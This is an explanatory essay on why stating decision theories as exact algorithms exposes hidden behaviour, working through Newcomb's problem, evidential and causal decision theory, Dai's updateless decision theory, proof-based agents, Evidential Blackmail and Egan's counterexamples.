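# Why writing a decision theory as an exact algorithm reveals behaviour that its verbal statement hides

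## What does it mean to state a decision theory as an algorithm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, especially when it is unsure of their outcomes. A decision theory is a general rule for choosing an act in a decision problem. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed many rules since. The leading rules agree on everyday problems and differ mostly in problems where another party, called a predictor, forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast.

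Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in simple examples dollars can stand in for it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. These probabilities can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying raises the probability of passing. A policy is a complete rule from possible observations to acts, such as taking an umbrella whenever the sky is grey and otherwise leaving it at home.

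Nearly everyone in this field agrees that an agent should maximise expected utility, but they disagree about counterfactuals, or what the agent should conclude would happen if it performed a given act.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in box B only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. Nozick asked the reader only to be almost certain that the forecast is correct. Later writers usually specify an accuracy, often 99%.

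| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Theorists have stated answers to this problem at four levels of precision. From loosest to most precise, these are a slogan, a formula, an algorithm that works on the problem written out as a program, and an algorithm specified completely enough to prove theorems about its behaviour.

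### Slogans and formulas

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) phrases the slogans as questions an agent might ask. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) asks which act would be the best news if she learned she had performed it. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) asks which act causes the best outcome. These questions are enough to guess what each will do with the boxes, but slogans can be inaccurate even as summaries. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, showed that "favour options with good effects" does not quite describe CDT. The guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them, and Hedden proposed renaming the theory accordingly.

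A formula settles more. For EDT it goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, which Armendt restates in essentially this form:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible states s of the world, and P(s | a) is the probability of the state given, as evidence, that the agent performs the act. In Newcomb's problem the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Learning that the agent takes one box makes it 99% likely that box B is full, and learning that she takes both makes it 99% likely that it is empty. So:

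- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin. Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT, but this is a slip, and they give the correct figure of $990,000 for the same odds a little later.

CDT needs a different weight. In the version of the philosopher David Lewis, it is

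EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a and K)

where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The vertical bar has gone. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, nothing the agent does can change that, and so the probability that box B is full is the same number p whichever act she considers:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

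Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more for every value of p. This is the argument from dominance, which says that an act is right if it does better in every possible state of the world. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) presents the problem as a clash between expected utility and dominance. Lewis's formula removes that clash, since maximising expected utility and following dominance give the same advice here, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the boxes. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrational people.

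CDT has other formulas. Robert Stalnaker used the probabilities of sentences of the form "if I did this, that would happen", and Brian Skyrms separated the factors an agent can influence from those she cannot. All the formulas lead the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The problem as a program

A decision theory's formula gives only the last steps of an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares note that theirs can be read as a step-by-step procedure: take the probabilities, compute the expected utility of each act, and perform the act with the highest. Before that procedure can begin, somebody has to read the story about the boxes, decide that the contents of box B are the state that matters, and write 0.99 in EDT's formula and an unvarying p in CDT's. The whole disagreement between EDT and CDT lies in these earlier steps.

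A full decision algorithm must also do the preparatory work. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask for a precisely defined process that starts from a description of the problem and identifies the best available decision. They do not expect anyone to run it, but they think a person who cannot define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it in practice.

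For such a process the description must itself be exact, and one way to make it exact is to write the decision problem as a program, here called a world program. It calls the agent's algorithm wherever the agent's choice makes a difference, and it returns a payoff. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, did this for Newcomb's problem. With the names changed a little, the program is:

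```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    # the predictor works out what the agent will do
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == "one" else 0
    # the agent stands in front of the boxes
    if agent() == "one":
        return box_b
    else:
        return box_a + box_b
```

The program calls `agent()` twice, once inside the predictor and once at the boxes. Both calls run the same code with no input, so they return the same answer. No deterministic `agent()` can therefore make `world()` return $1,001,000 or $0, which are two of the four outcomes in the payoff table. A predictor that is right 99% of the time needs an added random variable that reverses the forecast 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares model the predictor's error this way.

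The task is now to write `agent()`, which may read the text of `world()` and its own text, and should get the highest payoff it can. Slepnev requires the same `agent()` to do well in a variety of worlds that its author has not seen, so the author cannot cheat by just writing "return one". `agent()` has to reason about `world()` rather than run it, because `world()` would call `agent()`, which would run `world()` again, and so on without end.

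### Dai's algorithm

The most influential statement of what that reasoning should look like is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and an input X, a string of bits containing all your memories and sensory data, and you must choose an output string Y. You can't answer the question of how to choose Y by saying "Run S", because the question is what S should be.

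Dai proposes asking what follows from S returning Y, rather than some other string Z, on input X. The choice of Y directly affects any program that calls S on X, because that program receives Y and continues from there. It also indirectly affects any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as another program, or mathematical object, that contains S.

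McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out exactly what one has to supply before the algorithm is defined:

- the set of inputs X that it might receive and the set of outputs Y that it might return;
- a list of programs P1, P2, and so on, which are the programs the agent cares about, together with the execution histories (complete records of a run) that each might produce;
- a utility function U, which assigns a number to every combination E of histories, one history per program;
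- a "mathematical intuition" M, which takes an input, an output and a combination of histories, and returns the probability that the programs would run in that way if the algorithm returned that output on that input.

On receiving X, the algorithm computes for every possible output Y

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

with the sum running over all combinations E, and it returns the Y with the highest total.

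For Newcomb's problem, we can give the algorithm two programs, one in which the forecast is right and one in which it is wrong, and a utility function that weights their payoffs by 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the predictor's call to S returning whatever S returns at the boxes. The output "one" then scores $990,000 and the output "two" scores $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the algorithm reaches them by following each output through the two programs, without treating the act as evidence about the contents of a box.

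All of this depends on M. If the predictor's code calls S by name, M can easily trace the effects of S's output. If the predictor runs a different but equivalent program, M has to detect the equivalence, and Dai offers no method for that. He calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumes for now that the agent has a subroutine that can do it. McAllister observes that the definition also doesn't specify how much of the programs' source code M can read. Dai acknowledges that maximising expected utility over mathematical uncertainty is a placeholder, and he leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

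The algorithm also never updates its probabilities on its input X, a step most readers would expect. Dai's own first example, Counterfactual Mugging, shows the effect. A fair coin decides what happens to an agent that has $100. On heads, someone asks the agent to hand over the $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000 if a predictor forecasts that it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it considers only the $100 loss and refuses. Dai's algorithm, given the input "heads", still weights the heads and tails runs of the program at one half each. If the predictor is reliable, paying leaves the agent with $0 in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run. The algorithm therefore pays, because that averages $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing.

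Dai wrote the post partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) was slow to appear, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Dai's proposal as something like a guess at TDT. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it is running. Dai's proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent weighs its possible outputs by their consequences in all the programs it cares about, without first updating on what it observes. Under functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision implements. Dai's 2009 algorithm is now called UDT1, because he found a fault in it six months later and replaced it with UDT1.1, which picks a whole policy instead of a single output.

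### An algorithm one can prove things about

Nobody can prove that UDT1 takes one box, since the answer depends on a subroutine that nobody has written. To get a theorem, one has to put something definite in the place of M. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, used formal proof, in a construction that he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether a proof of a given statement exists. Its algorithm has three steps:

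1. If the system proves that the agent does not perform some act, perform that act at once.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff such that the system proves "if the agent performs this act, the world program returns this payoff". If some act has no such proof, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff found.

The proof that this agent takes one box depends on step 1, even though that instruction looks perverse. The proof system can easily prove two of the statements the agent needs from the text of the world program alone: if the agent returns "one", the program returns $1,000,000, and if the agent returns "two", the program returns $1,000. If the system also proved a rival statement, such as that one-boxing returns $42, the two statements about one-boxing would together prove that the agent does not take one box, since $42 is not $1,000,000. But when there is a proof that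 the agent will not perform some act, step 1 makes it perform such an act, so the system would have proved something false. This cannot happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. For the same reason, step 1 never takes effect. Step 2 must therefore find $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, and step 3 returns "one".

Every subroutine in this algorithm is specified, and the conclusion follows for any sound system that can carry out the two easy proofs. But the algorithm covers a limited range of problems. It needs a halting oracle, which no real computer has. The predictor in Slepnev's program also never errs, whereas Dai's unfinished algorithm can at least represent a predictor that is 99% accurate. Soares and Fallenstein point out that searching for proofs of definite payoffs fails in worlds that involve chance. A version that maximised expected utility would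 need to assign probabilities on the supposition that a fixed program returns something it does not return, and in 2015 they knew of no satisfactory way to do that.

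## Why would an exact statement show what a verbal one hides?

Dai's algorithm lacks a subroutine and Slepnev's needs a device that cannot exist, so neither was written for use. The case for writing such algorithms anyway has three premises:

1. People who apply a verbal rule usually have an answer in mind already, and they fill the gaps in the rule so as to reach it.
2. An algorithm has only its own text to go on. It must produce an output from that text on every problem in its range, including problems that contain the algorithm itself.
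3. Once an algorithm is on paper, anyone can prove things about its behaviour or build a problem on which it does badly.

If all three hold, writing a theory out should expose faults that years of discussion can miss.

### How readers fill the gaps

Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each following the rule "choose the act with the best consequences". Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

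Soares and Fallenstein describe two ways to reason about this game. One reader notes that identical programs must act alike, so she compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates. Another reader treats the other program's act as fixed, with probability p that it cooperates. Her expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, so she defects. Both have followed the rule, because it doesn't specify what else changes when the act changes. Each reader has settled that for herself, probably without noticing.

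Psychologists have studied this kind of slip more systematically. Hintzman (1990), in *Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?*, reviewed research on the errors people make when they reason unaided, and pointed out that psychologists are as prone to these errors as their subjects are. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2010), in *Computational models as aids to better reasoning in psychology*, concluded that scientists will make mistakes when they work out what a theory implies and when they explain it to each other, and recommended computer models as a remedy for both.

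The textbook chapter *From Words to Models* gives a good example. A person sees 300 lines at various angles and must decide quickly whether most of them lean left or right. In the model, the person gathers evidence in small steps. Each step adds a random number to a running total that starts at zero. The person answers "left" when the total passes +3 and "right" when it passes −3. If the lines lean equally both ways, the steps average zero. In 10,000 simulated trials, the two answers were about equally common and took 112 and 114 steps on average.

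Now suppose most lines lean left, so that the average step is slightly positive and "right" is a mistake. In the chapter's simulation with an average step of 0.03, about 90% of the answers were "left", but the average times for the two answers were still indistinguishable. According to the chapter, readers will probably expect mistakes to take longer than correct answers, because the total has to reach −3 against the drift.

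The swimmer is a bad comparison because she pushes against the current, and nothing in the model does. The total reaches −3 only through a run of chance steps. Reversing the sign of every step in a sequence that ends at −3 gives a sequence that ends at +3 after the same number of steps. With the chapter's settings, where the steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reversed sequence is more probable than the original by a factor of e^(2 × 0.03 × 3 / 0.3²) = e², or about 7.4. This factor is the same for long and short sequences, which is why mistakes are rarer than correct answers but no slower. Odds of 7.4 to 1 also mean that 88% of answers are correct, which is close to the simulated figure.

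Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, give a more everyday example. One 18-inch pizza is more food than two 12-inch pizzas, although it sounds like less. Its area is π × 9², or about 254 square inches, while the two smaller pizzas have a combined area of 2 × π × 6², or about 226. Most people who get this wrong know the formula for the area of a circle, but they don't think to use it until they have to write the comparison down. Guest and Martin argue that modelling makes scientists examine intuitions they would otherwise leave unexamined.

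These two examples show that people mispredict what follows from a definite rule, but they don't quite show that people bend a vague rule towards the answer they want. Research on dual-process theories, which explain reasoning as an interplay of fast intuition and slow deliberation, comes closer to the situation in decision theory. *Computational Models of Dual-Process Reasoning* calls these theories "largely verbal and underspecified" and turns their main assumptions into several distinct models. Purcell (2025) fitted models of this kind to people's answers, response times and confidence. A default model fitted around 70% of individuals best. A minority were better fitted by a model in which confidence in the first answer affects how much evidence a person needs before settling on a final one. People who had only the verbal theory could have had either model in mind.

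### Problems that contain the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that telling an agent to compare the available acts and return the best one does not fully specify a procedure, even though it seems to. It leaves open how to identify the available acts and what "would happen" if the agent performed each one.

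A reader of Newcomb's problem doesn't notice either gap, because the story lists two acts and describes what follows from each. But if the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, it returns exactly one output. To compare that output with any other, the agent has to suppose that the program returns the other one, which is mathematically false. This kind of supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

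People handle such suppositions quite well in conversation. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It makes sense to say that if P = NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and this would still seem sensible if somebody proved the conjecture false. In standard logic, however, every statement follows from a falsehood, so after such a proof "if P = NP, encryption would fail" and "if P = NP, encryption would be safe" would be equally valid. An algorithm needs a rule for picking the sensible one, which a person can do without a rule.

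The second premise is too strong. An algorithm can run forever or, as Slepnev's sometimes does, stop without an answer. An algorithm's author can also restrict the problems it accepts. But an algorithm's failure to answer is a definite fact that other people can discover, whereas a person applying a verbal rule will nearly always come up with some answer.

### Proofs and counterexamples

*Two Attempts* also contains an algorithm that illustrates the third premise. It takes a description of an agent and a world program, and is supposed to identify that agent's best act. Like Slepnev's algorithm, it uses Peano arithmetic and a halting oracle. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and, for each payoff, through the acts. It returns the first act for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent performs this act, the world program returns this payoff". If it finds no such proof,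 it returns the first act on its list.

Suppose the acts High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a one-line program that always returns Low. The best act is High. But the proof system can prove that this agent does not return Med. In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true, so the system also proves "if the agent returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it selects Med as the best act. Someone applying the verbal rule "find the act that provably pays most" would look up Med's payoff, see 2, and not encounter the problem.

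An exact statement also lets theorists prove when the fault cannot occur. Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, show that the algorithm does not make this mistake when it assesses itself. Suppose the system proved that the algorithm does not return Med. It would then also prove that Med yields 3, so the algorithm would return either Med or another act that provably yields 3. Because a sound system proves only truths, the algorithm must return another act, and that act really does yield 3. If the system never proves that the algorithm does not return some act, no misleading proof of this kind can arise.

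So the algorithm reasons reliably about itself but not about a much simpler program. It is unclear how much this should count against it. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it is meaningful to ask what would happen if a program that always returns Low "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent. Other agents that act on proofs can reason wrongly about themselves, such as one that takes five dollars when ten are on offer.

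Slepnev thought that people in the field usually stop before they state their ideas exactly. He listed the mistakes he saw most often in LessWrong discussions of decision theory. One was arguing about a problem's assumptions instead of working out what follows from them. He had done this himself with Newcomb's problem and thought he had lost months to it. Another was stopping when an idea seems good enough. Newcomers kept proposing the same few solutions, such as adding randomness to the agent, and he advised them to take one more step and ask whether they could make the idea precise.

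Slepnev thought it was a mistake to stop before writing an idea out exactly, even when the idea was good. In 2009 Yudkowsky mentioned that one could state part of his theory formally with a "Godelian diagonal", a technique for constructing statements that refer to themselves, but he did not write out the construction. When others did, they immediately had to ask what it did and how to prove it, and Slepnev traced the later research to those questions.

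Dai added that people often answer "the right solution to this problem is X" when the field needs a theory and reasons why that theory gives the right answers to this and other hard problems. The first premise describes this habit, since a person who starts from the answer does not need to state a rule. Dai also complained that people apply speculative ideas to their lives before anyone has worked out the details.

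The advice not to argue about assumptions drew the reasonable objection that Yudkowsky had made progress by questioning one, the usual assumption that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose independently. Slepnev conceded that questioning an assumption is fine if one then explores the alternative and finds something interesting. His list is one participant's impression of a forum, but his example of the Gödelian diagonal is a concrete case in which an exact statement led to questions that an informal remark had not.

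### Defining the best decision before approximating it

Soares and Fallenstein want a definition before any shortcuts because, as they argue in *Agent Foundations*, trusting a practical method requires understanding exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why it should solve it. *MIRI's Approach*, a statement of method from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, applies this idea to choosing research questions. It asks what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had lots of computing power. Faster computers alone will not solve a problem that would remain even then.

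The main comparison is with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe argued that a man must be hidden inside, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Mechanical Turk (example)*, notes that there was one. But Poe also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation like those Charles Babbage's machine performed follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Even if the machine's own move did, its opponent's would not.

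In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from the endings, assuming that each player always picks the best available move. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's reply, because it considers them all. No computer can build the full tree of moves, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Soares and Fallenstein think that without the ideas of trees and backtracking, it would have been very hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

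The comparison shows how an argument can seem sound until someone writes down the procedure it rules out. Poe would have been right to say that no machine of his day was big enough, but his argument was about necessity rather than size. Chess is less helpful as a guide to decision theory. Everybody agreed on what winning meant, so Shannon only had to find the procedure. Decision theorists disagree about which act is best when two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who defines the best decision has to take a side.

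Engineers have also often built working systems before anyone had a theory to explain them. Soares and Fallenstein accept this and limit their claim to applications where mistakes can put lives at risk. They have in mind AI systems more intelligent than people.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable agent that starts with a rough decision theory may not fix it by itself, because it judges any change to itself by the counterfactuals it already uses. Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns that someone will copy it and that it will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If it can change itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because this causes both programs to cooperate and raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If the same agent, with the same preferences, first gets the chance after the copying, it will refuse, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent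 of its own.

### Three kinds of finding

Writing a decision theory out exactly can bring three kinds of thing to light:

- A **missing step** is something the algorithm needs before it can run and that the verbal rule leaves out. CDT needs a causal model in which the agent's act is a single item, and a detailed physical description of the agent contains only transistors or neurons.
- An **undefined quantity** is an expression that has no value in some situations. EDT uses the probability of a state given an act, and if the agent is certain not to perform the act, calculating that probability means dividing by zero.
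- An **unintended consequence** is an output that a fully specified algorithm returns and its author did not want, such as the answer "Med" above.

A theorist may have to deal with the first two before the third can appear, since an algorithm with a gap in it returns nothing. How she fills the gap can also matter. In the example of High, Med and Low, the algorithm gives the right answer if High comes before Med on its list and the wrong answer otherwise. Few people would think to mention the order of a list when stating a decision theory in words.

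### Exact theories can be wrong

Being exact does not make a theory correct. The rule "Perform whichever act comes first in the alphabet" is exact, but it is a terrible way to make decisions. The random-walk model in *From Words to Models* predicts that mistakes take as long as correct answers, but people's mistakes are often faster and sometimes slower. Because this simple model made a definite prediction, psychologists could see that it was wrong.

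A program may also have a fault that the theory does not. *Implementations are not specifications*, a paper on computer models of the mind, warns against confusing a program with the theory it implements. The order of the list in the proof-searching algorithm could belong to the program rather than the theory. Some critics go further and argue that formalising a theory can obscure it.

Stating CDT exactly does little to settle the dispute over it. Given a causal model, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions provides an exact method for working out the effects of an act. One finds the agent's act in the model, cuts the links from its causes, sets it to the act being considered, and follows the effects forward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, this leaves the other program's act unchanged, so the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein consider this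 a mistake, while Lewis and many other philosophers consider it rational. Both sides accept that 2p + 1 is more than 2p, but they disagree about whether an agent that knows it is facing its own copy should hold the copy's act fixed.

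## What do evidential and causal decision theory leave unsaid?

The formulas for EDT and CDT are easy to use in Newcomb's problem because the problem description includes every number they need. In other problems, an agent that follows either formula soon needs instructions that the formula doesn't contain.

### EDT and acts with no probability

Probability theory defines the weight P(s | a) in EDT's formula as a ratio:

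P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

For an act that the agent is certain not to perform, the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this would affect an ideal EDT agent in any deterministic world. Such an agent performs exactly one act, and if it has an accurate enough description of the world, including itself, it gives every other act a probability of zero. It can then calculate the expected utility of the act it will perform, but has no other expected utility to compare it with.

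The obvious fix is to keep the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, so that the ratio has a value even if P(a) is one in a billion. But that value depends on what would explain such an unlikely act. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays (particles from space that can corrupt a computer's memory) hit its hardware.

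Suppose, for illustration, that the better act is worth 10, the worse act is worth 8, and an agent hit by cosmic rays would lose 5 by having itself reset. The agent believes it would take the better act only if it had been hit, so EDT scores that act at 10 − 5 = 5 and the worse act at 8. The agent therefore takes the worse act, which is consistent with its belief.

Every quantity in this calculation has a value, and the probabilities are correct, since an agent like this one should suspect a fault if it finds itself taking the better act. But the act doesn't cause the fault. Making the agent less certain doesn't help, since the scores would still be 5 and 8 if the chance of cosmic rays rose from one in a billion to one in ten. An agent that deliberately tried each act now and then would have a better source of uncertainty, but EDT's formula doesn't require this.

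### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case in which somebody can exploit an EDT agent for money. The agent trades on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force out the head of a company it has invested in and cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether it would pay her $100 million if she asked. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and she sends the agent a message asking for the money in exactly two situations:

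- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay;
- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse.

The message explains this procedure without revealing which situation has come about. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. The payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and the agent's willingness to pay is the reason it gets the message so often:

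| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Gets message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A defender of EDT could correctly reply that among agents that have received the message, those that pay lose less. But an agent that pays gets the message 99.6% of the time, while an agent that refuses gets it 0.4% of the time. If an EDT agent could commit before any message arrived, it would commit to refusing, because learning that it refuses would then raise its expected payoff by $99.6 million.

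The case needs an extremely good predictor. If the researcher were right only 99% of the time, most messages that reached a refusing agent would be mistakes, sent when there was no scandal. The chance of a scandal given the message and a refusal would be about 28%. The expected loss would be $43 million, so EDT would refuse to pay. With such a low prior chance of a scandal, EDT pays only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%. If the prior chance were 20%, an accuracy of about 90% would be enough.

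### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news, or choosing acts because they are good signs. Ellery Eells replied that an agent who knows enough about herself will rarely do this. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) explains Eells's defence with an imaginary gene that causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke. Smoking is harmless in this example, but smokers get cancer more often than other people, so a naive follower of EDT gives up smoking to avoid the bad news.

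Eells's point was that the gene affects her choice through something she can notice, such as a craving or "tickle" for a cigarette. Once she notices the craving, she has her evidence about the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it:

P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving and not smoking)

EDT then lets her smoke if she enjoys it, which is also what CDT recommends.

Soares and Fallenstein designed Evidential Blackmail so that this defence wouldn't apply. The scandal doesn't affect the agent's motives, and before the message arrives, it is independent of the agent's readiness to pay. The two become linked only because the researcher considers both when she decides whether to send the message, and the agent knows that she sent it. Refusing therefore still implies a scandal however well the agent understands its own motives, unless it understands them so well that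 it is certain it will pay. In that case, the probability of a scandal given a refusal is 0/0 again.

Others have changed EDT's formula. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for cases in which EDT would mislead the agent. In those cases, the agent replaces the true conditional probabilities with fictitious ones that must be equal for all acts. In the blackmail case, a scandal would then have the same probability whether or not the agent paid, so the agent would refuse to pay. But this change would also remove the feature that distinguished EDT's formula from CDT's.

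### Finding the act in a causal model

An agent that follows CDT refuses the blackmailer without any patch. In the version that uses causal graphs, which Vassend traces to 1994 work by Meek and Glymour, each relevant variable is a node, and arrows run from each cause to its effects. No arrow runs from the payment to the scandal, so setting the payment to "yes" or "no" doesn't change the probability of a scandal. Paying therefore costs $100 million with no benefit.

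Before anyone can apply the rule "choose the act with the best effects", they have to draw a causal graph with a single node for the act. If the agent is a computer, they have to identify that node among its transistors, and the rule doesn't specify how. Soares and Fallenstein think it should be possible to draw a line around some of the transistors and call the result "the act", but that this may become hard when, for example, the agent runs on several machines at once.

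Causal decision theory can recommend different plans depending on where the act node is placed in the causal graph, even though both graphs can be accurate. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, and for which some acts take more computation than others. Suppose an elaborate plan is worth 10 and a simple plan is worth 8, but the computation behind the elaborate plan generates heat that reduces its value by 5. If the act node is the final signal to the motors, the heat comes before the act. Cutting the links into the node then leaves the heat the same for both plans, so the elaborate plan wins by 2. If the node covers the whole computation, the heat is an effect of the act, so the elaborate plan is worth only 5 and the simple plan wins by 3.

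Treating the act as one indivisible item is often a reasonable shortcut, but Soares and Fallenstein worry that a model without the transistors may also lack the information the agent needs to identify its best act.

### Egan's counterexamples

The probabilities in Lewis's formula for CDT can change while the agent is deciding. These changes don't affect CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, but in 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which they matter a great deal.

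In one of them, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to do this unless she is a psychopath herself, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, gives the outcomes numbers. Pressing is worth +10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0. If she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that she is a psychopath, CDT's formula gives

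- press: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9
- don't press: 0

So she decides to press. But the decision is strong evidence that she is a psychopath, and if she recalculates, she finds that pressing is worth nearly −90. If she then decides not to press, she becomes confident that she isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks worth nearly +10 again.

Egan thought that CDT implies that she should press the button, and that this is plainly wrong. Wedgwood agrees that she should not press it, and he concludes that CDT needs replacing. His own theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does, but compares acts only within each possible state of the world.

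Egan's other main case, Murder Lesion, is better for working through by hand. The agent is aiming a gun at a tyrant called Alfred. If she kills him, life in her country improves (+10). If she shoots and misses, he makes life much worse (−30). If she doesn't shoot, nothing changes (0). A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands tremble. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot and every shot misses. Among the rest, 10% shoot and every shot hits.

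These numbers come from *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2012). They imply that 24% of people shoot and that two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. CDT's formula uses the initial 20% chance of a lesion and scores shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for not shooting. EDT uses the two-thirds chance and scores shooting at about −17.

### Deliberation with a stopping point

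Joyce argues that Egan misapplied CDT by making the agent act on her first calculation. He compares her to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. She can work out the odds without looking, but it would be foolish to bet on them when she could look without penalty.

Joyce therefore separates two rules. An agent should always evaluate her acts using her current probabilities, but she should act on that evaluation only when those probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. In Murder Lesion, the fact that shooting currently looks best to her is evidence of this kind, because it raises the probability that she will shoot and therefore the probability that she has the lesion.

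Brian Skyrms had turned this sort of reasoning into an exact procedure in 1990. In outline, the agent:

1. calculates the expected utility of each act from her current probabilities;
2. averages these utilities, weighting each act by how likely she thinks she is to perform it;
3. raises the probability of acts that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it;
4. adjusts the probabilities of the states to match, and starts again, stopping when nothing changes.

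Step 3 needs a definite rule. In one that Joyce gives as an example, the agent multiplies each act's probability by its utility and divides by the average, on a scale where the worst outcome counts as zero. In Murder Lesion this means adding 30 to every utility, so shooting scores 32 and refraining scores 30. The first round goes as follows:

- average utility: 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48
- new probability of shooting: 0.24 × 32 / 30.48 ≈ 0.252

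For step 4, suppose she keeps her view that two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and that one in 19 of the people who refrain have it:

- new probability of the lesion: 0.252 × 2/3 + 0.748 × 1/19 ≈ 0.207
- new utility of shooting, on the original scale: 0.207 × (−30) + 0.793 × 10 ≈ 1.7

Shooting still looks better than refraining, but by less than before. Each further round closes about a sixth of the remaining gap. The process settles when the probability of the lesion reaches 25%, because shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining. Joyce says that at that point she may shoot, refrain or toss a coin.

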